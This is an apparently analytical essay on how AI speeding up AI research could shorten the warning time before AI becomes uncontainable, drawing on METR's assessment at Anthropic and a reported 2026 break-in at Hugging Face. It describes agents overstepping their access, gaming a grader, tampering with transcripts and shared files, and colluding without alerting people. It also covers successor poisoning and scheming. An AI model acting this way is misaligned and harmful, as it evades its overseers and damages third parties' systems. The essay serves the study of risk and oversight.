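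If the automation of AI research stalled at 90% of the tasks, progress could be at most ten times as fast as with people alone, so a three-year warning window could not fall below 3.6 months. That minimum would no longer hold if AI learned the remaining tasks, and a bottleneck that delays the acceleration can also make it more abrupt when it comes. For example, if AI does 90% of the tasks a thousand times as fast as people, research is 9.9 times as fast as without AI. If a new system can do 99% of the tasks at that speed, research becomes 91 times as fast.

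### Limits to parallel work

Even with full automation and plenty of chips, a million researchers may not be able to work on the same problem at once. The usual growth equation allows for some duplicated effort through the exponent λ, but it puts no limit on how much extra researchers can speed up progress. With a λ of 0.6, the equation gives progress about 4,000 times as fast for a million times as many researchers.

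Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that adding researchers can speed up R&D only so much, because some steps have to happen in sequence. He imagines engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. However many join the team, they can't do it in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. A good simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but somebody has to build it first.

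Trammell calls tools that coordinate research labour and equipment "parallelization technology". Anthropic's agent teams are one example, since they let a single project productively use more computing power. In Trammell's model, useful research effort equals the labour and equipment available or the amount that current tools can coordinate, whichever is smaller.

Two limits could keep AI research from accelerating. The first is that many computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make any single experiment finish sooner. The second is coordination, since a million researchers need a million different things worth doing and have to learn from one another's results. A company can't avoid the problem by trying everything at once. Even if each parameter in a ten-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, a device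 that stored every possible combination would be too large for light to cross within the age of the universe.

After full automation, the pace of progress depends on how quickly coordination tools improve. If they keep up with the growing workforce, the usual forecast of accelerating progress holds and the warning window keeps shrinking. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology as a whole, progress still accelerates, but less quickly. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. The window is then shorter than under human research, but it does not keep shrinking.

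Automated researchers would have some advantages over people here. New copies of a model can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs immediately, so Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many can work together. Individual systems may also become more intelligent, which helps research without adding more researchers. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell says a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, though he expects developers to make AI teams more varied over time.

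Trammell does not claim that these limits will prevent an intelligence explosion, or even delay one. Researchers have barely studied how large the limits are, and historical estimates of r are of little help because no past research workforce grew as fast as one made up of AI agents could. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed period and observing when additional agents begin to duplicate work. Until someone runs this experiment, the limits are a reason to widen forecasts of the window's length rather than to expect a long window.

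### The time each round takes

Solomonoff's doublings reach infinity after four years because each takes half as long as the one before. Ord asks what happens if rounds of research can't keep getting shorter. He calls the length of a round the generation time, by analogy with the time from one infection to the next in an epidemic.

A curve has a vertical asymptote if it rises without limit as it approaches some finite date. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive rounds, and let each round add some amount to capability. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

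1. The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite.
2. The amounts added to capability have an infinite sum.

The proof has three cases. If the first sum is infinite, only finitely many rounds fit in before any date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the second sum is finite, capability never passes a certain level. If the first sum is finite and the second is infinite, infinitely many rounds take place before a finite date, and capability passes every level by then.

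The first condition, that the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time, is hard to meet. Rounds that keep halving in length, like Solomonoff's, satisfy it, and capability then reaches infinity even if each round adds only one point. But if the rounds take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit, so capability doesn't reach infinity by any finite date, however much each round adds. A minimum round length also rules out an asymptote. If every round takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year.

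Growth can nevertheless be superexponential. Suppose each round adds the square of the present capability. Starting from 10, capability goes to 110, then to 12,210, then to about 149 million. If capability grew continuously under the same rule, it would become infinite at a finite date, but with rounds of fixed length it is finite at every date. Li and colleagues obtained a similar result in a model with a fixed delay between an improvement and its use in research. Any such delay prevents infinite growth in the model, but if r is above 1, the total number of doublings eventually grows exponentially.

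Smooth growth can also be superexponential without an asymptote, though only for a narrow range of growth functions. Ord's example is a growth rate of f(A) = A log A, which could arise if A is the number of automated researchers and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from one another. The time from A₁ to A₂ is ln(ln A₂/ln A₁). Going from 10 to 100 takes as long as going from 100 to 10,000 or from 10,000 to 100 million, so the doubling time keeps falling, but A never reaches infinity in a finite time.

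Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. If a round of length T multiplies capability by a factor G, the doubling time is

D = T/log₂ G.

Suppose every round takes three months, and successive rounds multiply capability by 2, 4, 8 and 16. The doubling time falls from 3 months to 1.5, then 1, then 0.75. Because each round still takes three months, capability cannot become infinite at a finite date, though someone who sees only the falling doubling times might expect it to.

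The distinction also affects how far the window can shrink. The doublings within a round arrive together in one new system. If one system shows the first clear sign of danger and a later system is the first that people can't contain, they have at least one full round to respond. But if a single round raises capability sixteenfold, and the level that shows clear danger is only eightfold below the level people can't contain, the new system may pass both at once, leaving no window. A minimum generation time therefore protects the window only if the gain per round stays small enough.

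Training runs are the clearest example of such a minimum. Chan and colleagues report that a run can currently take three months or more, and an automated researcher has to wait for it just as a person does. Companies could partly avoid the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training. More efficient training would also let them reach a given level of capability sooner. But a company that doubles its training efficiency has to choose between building an equally capable system in six weeks and spending the full three months on a better one. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much such slow processes would limit progress, and they consider it unclear how much companies can work around them.

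Some loops are much faster. An AI system can take just seconds to rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives it tools and organises its work. Ord expects such loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same. At the other extreme, developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Ord thinks AI could shorten many of these loops substantially, but that each would eventually reach a minimum duration.

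### From acceleration to a steady machine pace

If each round of improvement multiplies capability by a constant factor, Ord's argument suggests that progress would pass through four phases. First, human researchers produce exponential growth. As AI takes over their work, rounds get shorter and growth accelerates. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at the pace of machines. Finally, improvements run out and progress levels off.

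The table applies this to a warning window of three rounds, with invented numbers.

| Phase | Length of each round | Warning window |
|---|---|---|
| Human-speed exponential | 12 months | 36 months |
| Acceleration | 9, then 6, then 3 months | 18 months |
| Machine-speed exponential | 3 months | 9 months |
| Saturation | 3 months, with smaller and smaller gains | More than 9 months, or no end |

In the third phase the window has stopped shrinking, but at nine months it is a quarter of its original length, and most laws take longer than that to pass. For people who have to respond, how short the rounds get and when the acceleration ends therefore matter much more than the absence of an asymptote.

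The fourth phase would help most if it began before AI became too capable to contain, because the window would then never close. Ord lists several reasons why progress might level off well below the limits of intelligence itself: neural networks or silicon chips might be poor designs compared with what is physically possible, or some skills might have no training data. Davidson and Houlden's median guess is that software will reach its limits after 11 years' worth of progress. If that is roughly right, saturation would keep AI containable only if the dangerous level is more than 11 years' worth of progress away when full automation begins, or if other obstacles stop progress sooner.

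## How much AI is speeding up AI research now

AI companies publish figures on how much of their own research AI does, and in autumn 2026 METR spent eleven weeks at one of them, Anthropic, to find out whether the company was progressing faster. These figures measure different things. The share of work is the part of the research that AI does. The research speed-up is how many times faster AI progresses with AI assistance than without it. Self-sustaining acceleration is progress that keeps accelerating even if human labour and computing power stop growing. A constant twofold speed-up would halve the warning time once, but self-sustaining acceleration would keep shortening it.

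### How a large share of the work can bring a small speed-up

If researchers at a company spent a quarter of their time writing code and AI took over 80% of that work, coding would take only 5% of their old working week. They would finish a week's work in 80% of the time, or 1.25 times as fast. But research also needs computing power. If labour has a third of the weight in progress and computing power two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill proposed for OpenAI, progress would be only about 8% faster. Time spent checking the AI's code would reduce that gain.

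According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic reports a similar share, with its model Claude writing more than 80% of the code the company adds to its products and tools. It also says a typical engineer adds eight times as much code per quarter as between 2021 and 2025. Anthropic also asks each new model to make some training code run faster. The best result rose from about three times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Nobody outside the company had audited these numbers, which it published days after filing to go public. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

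Even so, eight times as much code may imply a substantial gain. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would let them do only twice as many projects and write twice as much code. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that they are using code in place of other work, perhaps by testing ideas they would once have thought through first.

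How much researchers gain from extra code depends on how well it can replace their other work. If σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 1 and researchers still spend half their time coding, eight times as much code raises their output by the square root of eight, or 2.8-fold. But Kwa assumes that code is still as useful and concise as it was before 2025. If AI needs twice as many lines to do the same thing, the effective increase in code is only fourfold, and output doubles. Extra code can also achieve little if it doesn't lead to more good ideas. A reader who replied to Kwa said they could now test more product ideas, but found good ones about as often as before.

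In OpenAI's measurements, its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task, spends half an hour instructing it and checking its result, and does the task by hand if the agent fails. At a 23% success rate, the task takes the researcher 2.8 hours on average, which is 1.07 times as fast as without the agent. At 46%, it takes 2.1 hours, which is 1.4 times as fast. In this example, doubling the success rate makes the time saved about five times as large, because at 23% the half hour of instructing and checking cancels out most of the benefit.

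Anthropic also estimated in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It used its own models to rate the work. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated these figures and projected that Claude would lead the research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His projection assumes the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work Claude has already taken over. Even if he is right about Claude's share, that share doesn't show how fast the research will go.

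### What employees report

Anthropic's employees estimate a much larger speedup from AI than any measure of the company's progress shows. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls and interviews, users of the best internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

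The meaning of a productivity multiplier is not obvious. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a definition for an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. AI makes employees four times as productive if the company would do equally well without AI but with employees who did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Someone who writes code twelve times as fast with AI may still fall far short of a fourfold gain by this definition. According to the essay, such a gain was very unlikely for the models Anthropic had at the time.

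METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of surveys in May, in its review of the company's February risk report. METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Infobae reports that METR also considered the October polls very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

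Twelvefold productivity could still produce a much smaller research speed-up. If progress grows with the cube root of labour, twelve times as much labour makes progress only 2.3 times as fast. METR found a similar speed-up by a different method.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on work done at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They conducted about 15 interviews and examined data on training, computing power, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and the test scores of unreleased models. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR accepted no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

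METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. This range reflects the investigators' judgement and is wider than the statistical uncertainty in their main measurement.

That measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and estimated that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterward, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's finding that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

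Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 (the document describing the model's tests and risks) had earlier given an acceleration of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes the newest models, which are unreleased. The Indian Express reports that METR had data on three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October. Their scores are the most relevant evidence on the current pace, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the tests.

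The estimate also depends on the choice of models and methods. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

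The table below shows how these differences affect a warning window that would have lasted 36 months at the earlier pace. It assumes that the new pace stays constant and that points on the index measure the distance to dangerous capabilities, neither of which METR claims.

| Estimate of the new pace | Multiple of the earlier pace | Warning window |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the alternative analyses | 1.1 | 33 months |
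| Low end of METR's judgement | 1.3 | 28 months |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 26 months |
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 | 19 months |
| High end of METR's judgement | 3 | 12 months |

Epoch's own index has risen almost linearly since 2024, which makes a near doubling at one leading company surprising. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's version contains more programming and agent tasks, whereas the higher end of Epoch's is influenced more by progress in mathematics. He considers Anthropic's version more worth watching, because programming agents matter more for AI that improves AI. But Chan and Huamani report METR's own caution that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can mark.

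### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

A company can progress faster for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well straight lines, accelerating curves and other shapes predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

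METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. Compute still contributed to progress, but growth at the same rate as before can't explain why progress sped up. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

If the earlier pace was 1 and the present pace is 2, AI's 80% of the increase is 0.8. Anthropic would therefore be progressing at 1.2 without the additional AI assistance, so an acceleration of 2 corresponds to a research speed-up of about 1.7. With the same 80%, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 becomes a speed-up of roughly 1.2 to 2.1. Researchers already had some help from AI in 2024 and 2025, so a comparison with research that uses no AI would give somewhat higher numbers.

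METR's staff had not expected a result this large. They reasoned that improvements get harder to find and depend on computing power, so a company would need much more of some other input to progress noticeably faster. Mowshowitz adds that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what could slow progress. METR could publish its conclusions and state that they depended on missing evidence, but readers can't check whether that evidence supports them. Even researchers at METR and Anthropic who saw all the data were unsure how to interpret it.

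ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports how Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and show rivals how to go faster. The second reason is serious if faster progress is the danger, but it also means that outsiders can read less of an investigation when it explains an acceleration better.

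### Anthropic's own estimates and its warning threshold

In its August risk report, Anthropic stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Benzinga (2026), the company had become less confident in that judgement because its models had begun to do too well on its most concrete tests for further gains to be visible.

METR also read the private version of the risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less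 than two".

In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling of its pace. That month's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up factor of at least 1.5, according to Mowshowitz. When METR's report appeared on 5 November, McCandlish wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own. He gave no new figure, writing that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research, but promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

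These statements conflict less than they seem to because they use different baselines. The August report compares research with and without AI, while METR's headline compares the current pace with an earlier one. If a company progresses twice as fast as before, partly for reasons other than AI, it can truthfully say that AI has not yet doubled its speed. The differences matter mainly because Anthropic has committed to a threshold.

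That threshold is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing the risks of more capable models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading her colleagues' report and the policy, saying that Anthropic appears to have passed the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration" (quoted by Mowshowitz). McCandlish promised that the coming analysis would show where the company stands against the policy.

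A threshold of two is hard to use as an alarm if reasonable methods put the speedup anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, because a company and its critics can each choose a method that supports their position. Waiting until every method gives a figure above two would settle the argument, but by then the actual speedup might be considerably higher.

### Why a twofold speed-up may not sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops in AI research do not yet sustain themselves, and Naam estimates that they would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to do so. Both claims are consistent with METR's estimate, because a company can work twice as fast even if each improvement does not make the next one come sooner.

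Anthropic kept adding chips during the period METR studied. Suppose computing power contributed half of the earlier pace of progress, the share Davidson and Houlden assume for AI progress in general, and software improvements contributed the other half. If the earlier pace is 1 and computing power still contributes 0.5, software must now contribute 1.5, three times as much as before, for the total to reach 2. If Anthropic then stopped buying chips, the total would immediately fall to 1.5, and probably lower, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments than they had planned on. Whether progress then sped up again would depend on r, the returns to research effort. METR's measurement can't show whether it would, because Anthropic was still expanding at the time.

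Other evidence suggests that AI still lacks some abilities that a self-sustaining loop would need. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions from two unpublished papers to agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result when tested on one of the questions. Two papers are a small sample, and the original researchers may have been demanding judges. The test also dates from July, four months before METR's report and before Anthropic had finished training Model 3 and Model 4, so later systems might do better.

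Anthropic employees told METR in interviews that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself. If people still choose the direction of the research and correct its mistakes, the pace depends partly on how many good researchers a company employs, and AI can't yet multiply that number.

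METR nevertheless sees a significant risk of further acceleration. It found no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would stop models from improving over the next 12 months. But its understanding of these obstacles changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it has little confidence in its current view. METR could also have underestimated the pace, for example by giving too little weight to signs that some growth rates had recently risen again.

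## Whether dangerous misalignment comes before or after the acceleration

The feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research does not yet seem to sustain itself, so if a steep acceleration is coming, most of it still lies ahead. Whether that acceleration shortens the warning time depends on the order of three events: the first clear sign of misalignment, the start of the acceleration, and AI systems becoming able to escape containment. If AI systems can escape before progress speeds up, the acceleration does not shorten the warning time. If the first clear sign comes only when progress is already very fast, hardly any warning time is left.

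### How the order changes the window

In Chan and colleagues' calibration for fully automated research, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. Suppose each doubling took 4.5 months before the acceleration, and four doublings separate the first clear sign from the loss of containment.

| First clear sign | Loss of containment | Warning window |
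|---|---|---|
| Four or more doublings before the acceleration starts | By the time it starts | 18 months |
| As the acceleration starts | Four doublings later | 12.5 months |
| Eight doublings after it starts | Twelve doublings after it starts | 1.4 months |

The window of 12.5 months is 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁴)/(1 − 0.76), and multiplying that by 0.76⁸ gives 1.4 months.

The average pace is a poor guide to these windows. The first twelve doublings of the acceleration take 18 months, so four doublings take six months on average, but the first four take 12 months and the last four take less than 1.5 months. Doubling the speed of all AI progress would halve every window, while moving the sign from the start of the acceleration to eight doublings later makes the window nine times shorter.

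A warning sign that comes even slightly before the acceleration leaves most of the warning time intact. If the sign comes two doublings before the acceleration starts and AI becomes uncontainable two doublings after, the window is about 17 months. If AI became uncontainable before any acceleration, people would have the full 18 months after the sign, but the danger would also arrive earliest, so a long window doesn't mean that danger is far off. The gap of four doublings between the sign and uncontainable AI is invented, and the real gap might depend on whether dangerous misalignment comes before or after the acceleration.

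### The break-in at Hugging Face

The case for an early sign rests mainly on incidents in 2026, especially the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on what its agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on six days at OpenAI, about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents sent one another.

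The trouble began in May, when agents were given tasks they could not complete. According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. It tried to get online through Artifactory, a service that supplied the agents with software packages, and failed. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note on the same service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using the service as a message board.

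By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through Artifactory, and around then an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and going online without permission. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, staff traced a security alert to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym but advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. OpenAI took it offline, closed the gaps it had found, switched to a fresh copy and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

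In ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, without the safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure what the models could do. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran an internal research model, and most of the others ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

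According to a reconstruction by Wijk and colleagues, on the evening of 8 July an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a new way to leave messages on Artifactory and asked for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting there, and they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They could have submitted these flags and passed. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. The agents spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

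One agent with a large budget took over the research of the agent that had started the board and assigned work to hundreds of others. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might help the rest. They also began looking for records on Hugging Face that might show how the grader worked. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 had joined in, including more than 90% of those already established on the board. OpenAI reports that they went from controlling part of one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

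Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running simultaneously, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face could tell that AI agents were responsible, but not which model was behind them. On 17 July, OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence that the attackers were its own agents only on 20 July, after a separate alert about its own systems.

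### Whether this was a clear sign, and an early one

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One of them continued anyway: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting people and none that did. Ethical objections rarely made a difference, though one agent refused to take part and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it regarded this as manipulation.

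There have been other incidents like the break-in. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. OpenAI responded to the July incident by stopping all training of the model mainly responsible.

If the break-in counts as the first clear sign of dangerous misalignment, that sign probably came before the acceleration. In September, Chan and colleagues judged that the productivity gains from automating AI research were not yet large enough to trigger an intelligence explosion, though they thought the newest systems were probably getting close. At least part of the warning time would then come before AI progress speeds up.

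However, a sign is useful only if people recognise it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI shut the test down about eight weeks after one of its teams noticed an agent on the message board, which is longer than the whole 1.4-month window in the table.

OpenAI regards the incident as an outlier that required an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. This result is more reassuring for customers than for automated research, because OpenAI says its internal research systems, which would do the work of improving AI, often run without the safeguards it builds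 into its products.

### Why AI might automate research before it can overpower people

Danger might come after the acceleration because AI research may be among the first kinds of work companies automate, while overpowering people seems to require much more. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra says that AI systems probably could not drive humanity fully extinct until they could sustain themselves without people. She calls this a "pretty late milestone", but thinks AI will more likely than not reach it within ten years.

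The July agents were also far from impossible to contain. Hugging Face stopped them by cutting off their access, and some of the agents that noticed their credentials no longer worked decided to wait for the service to recover. If AI becomes capable of research well before it can defeat such measures, there will be a period Cotra calls "crunch time". The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* describes it as a potentially short window in which AI can greatly speed up AI research but is not yet completely beyond human control.

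But hacking is as well suited to automation as AI research is, because it also happens on computers and is easy to check. A stolen password, for example, either works or doesn't. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and took over another company's servers. Kirgis and colleagues tested Claude agents that same month, but researchers rejected both of the papers those agents wrote. If escape mainly requires hacking, AI may be able to escape before it can do research without people.

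The warning window closes when people can no longer contain AI, so extinction is also the wrong threshold for it. An AI running in enough places could be impossible to shut down even if it still depended on people for electricity and new chips. Chan and colleagues warn that systems more capable than those of July might keep operating outside their developers' computers and form networks that are hard to contain. Cotra herself expects milestones weaker than self-sufficiency to be more relevant to policy.

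The order also depends on the definition of automated research. Cotra counts AI research as fully automated once dismissing the leading company's entire technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%. Progress could start accelerating well before then. An AI that became uncontainable shortly before full automation would therefore count as early under Cotra's definition, but it could still arrive in the middle of the acceleration.

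### Why danger might arrive with the acceleration

In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a September 2023 talk to the company's staff, Davidson suggested that AI able to do all AI research might make software progress perhaps ten times as fast. Davidson added that this might happen just as extremely dangerous capabilities were emerging and safety techniques that had worked until then were failing. If so, the acceleration and the dangers would coincide because the same systems would cause both.

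Research and escape require many of the same skills. Both take days of work, and both go better if an AI can recover from failed attempts and coordinate with other copies of itself. OpenAI had trained its internal research model to be persistent and to collaborate, and these qualities made the July attack possible. OpenAI found that the longer it let agents reason about a task, the more likely they were to join the message board. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Persistent agents that could not solve a problem looked for a way around it. Research consists largely of problems that nobody has solved, so a company that automates it will constantly give its agents such problems.

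The overlap is only partial. Choosing a good research question requires judgement that AI still lacks, whereas a lasting escape would require stealth. The July agents were not stealthy, since they crashed the service they depended on and set off several alerts.

### How a system could corrupt its successor

Automated research would also give AI systems influence over the models that come after them. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors. An AI that does research may write the data a new model learns from, the program that scores its answers and the tests meant to reveal bad behaviour. By altering any of these, it could give the new model a tendency the developers did not choose, or keep them from noticing one.

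Two events in July resemble parts of this process. In the first, an agent replaced a trusted file in shared storage with its own version under the same name. It was trying to pass its own task rather than shape a future model. Later tests could have run the replacement, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did. Then, on 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. These cases show that agents can tamper with things that later systems will trust, and that one model can benefit from another's misconduct without any plan between them.

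Corruption can be unintentional. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent was supposed to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a way to read the original, copied it and received full credit, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI later found that such cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had both become more common over the training runs behind the model that led the attack. If AI systems design the training tasks and check the results, people will have fewer chances to notice such mistakes before the next model learns from them.

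An AI that wanted its successor to share its goals would have to know how to train a chosen goal into a model, which its own developers cannot do reliably. Sabotage, such as weakening a safety test, would be easier because it doesn't require that knowledge. Developers could guard against sabotage by having people check all the work, but Cotra told 80,000 Hours that constant checking would slow progress, while trusting the systems without good reason could give them the power to take over.

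The investigation of the July attack ran into a version of this problem. Wijk and colleagues had far more text than they could read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case an agent had submitted malicious code with a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. They did not see the model lie to them, but were not confident they would have noticed.

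If a misaligned system corrupts its successor, the warning window may close sooner than the table implies. A system doesn't need to break out of containment if people trust it and give it the access it needs. In the table, people have 12.5 months if the first clear sign comes just as the acceleration starts. But they may have no time if they have already handed the research to a misaligned system that they can no longer check.

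In *How will we update about scheming?*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated a chance of about 25% that the first AIs able to make top human experts obsolete would be scheming. By scheming he means that a misaligned AI seeks power and plots against its creators, for example by pretending to share their goals. AIs that capable could presumably also do all AI research, so his estimate implies roughly the same chance that strategic deception is already present when that research becomes fully automated.

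### Whether crude cheating predicts strategic deception

The July agents cheated on a test and discussed it openly in their reasoning, while a schemer would behave well until it could gain something by misbehaving. Their cheating was a warning about scheming, the danger that matters most, only if crude cheating is evidence that scheming will follow. Otherwise, the first clear sign of scheming may be still to come.

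The agents already showed several of the habits that scheming would require. They knew that their actions were unwanted, put the group's aims above their instructions and didn't report one another. Of the agents that Wijk and colleagues examined, at least 20% showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% falsified part of the record, apparently in small trials. They were trying to fool an automated grader, but that was the only obstacle they thought they faced. The July attack provides little evidence of what the agents would have done if people had started stopping such behaviour and become the obstacle themselves.

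On the other hand, Wijk and colleagues found few signs that agents were trying to hide from people, and most of those were weak. The clearest signs were cases like the malicious code with a harmless description, which targeted Hugging Face rather than OpenAI. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. An agent can try to pass a test without having any goal that lasts beyond it.

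*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* argues more broadly against the inference. Reasoning models have a lot of knowledge about how developers train AI, can think through many steps and sometimes cheat. A few years ago, that might have seemed enough to produce scheming. Yet their written reasoning shows no trace of scheming in ordinary training, even in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers put no pressure on that reasoning to look harmless. This is reassuring as long as models need to write their plans in words people can read. But Transformer points out that future systems might communicate mainly with one another, in code or languages of their own.

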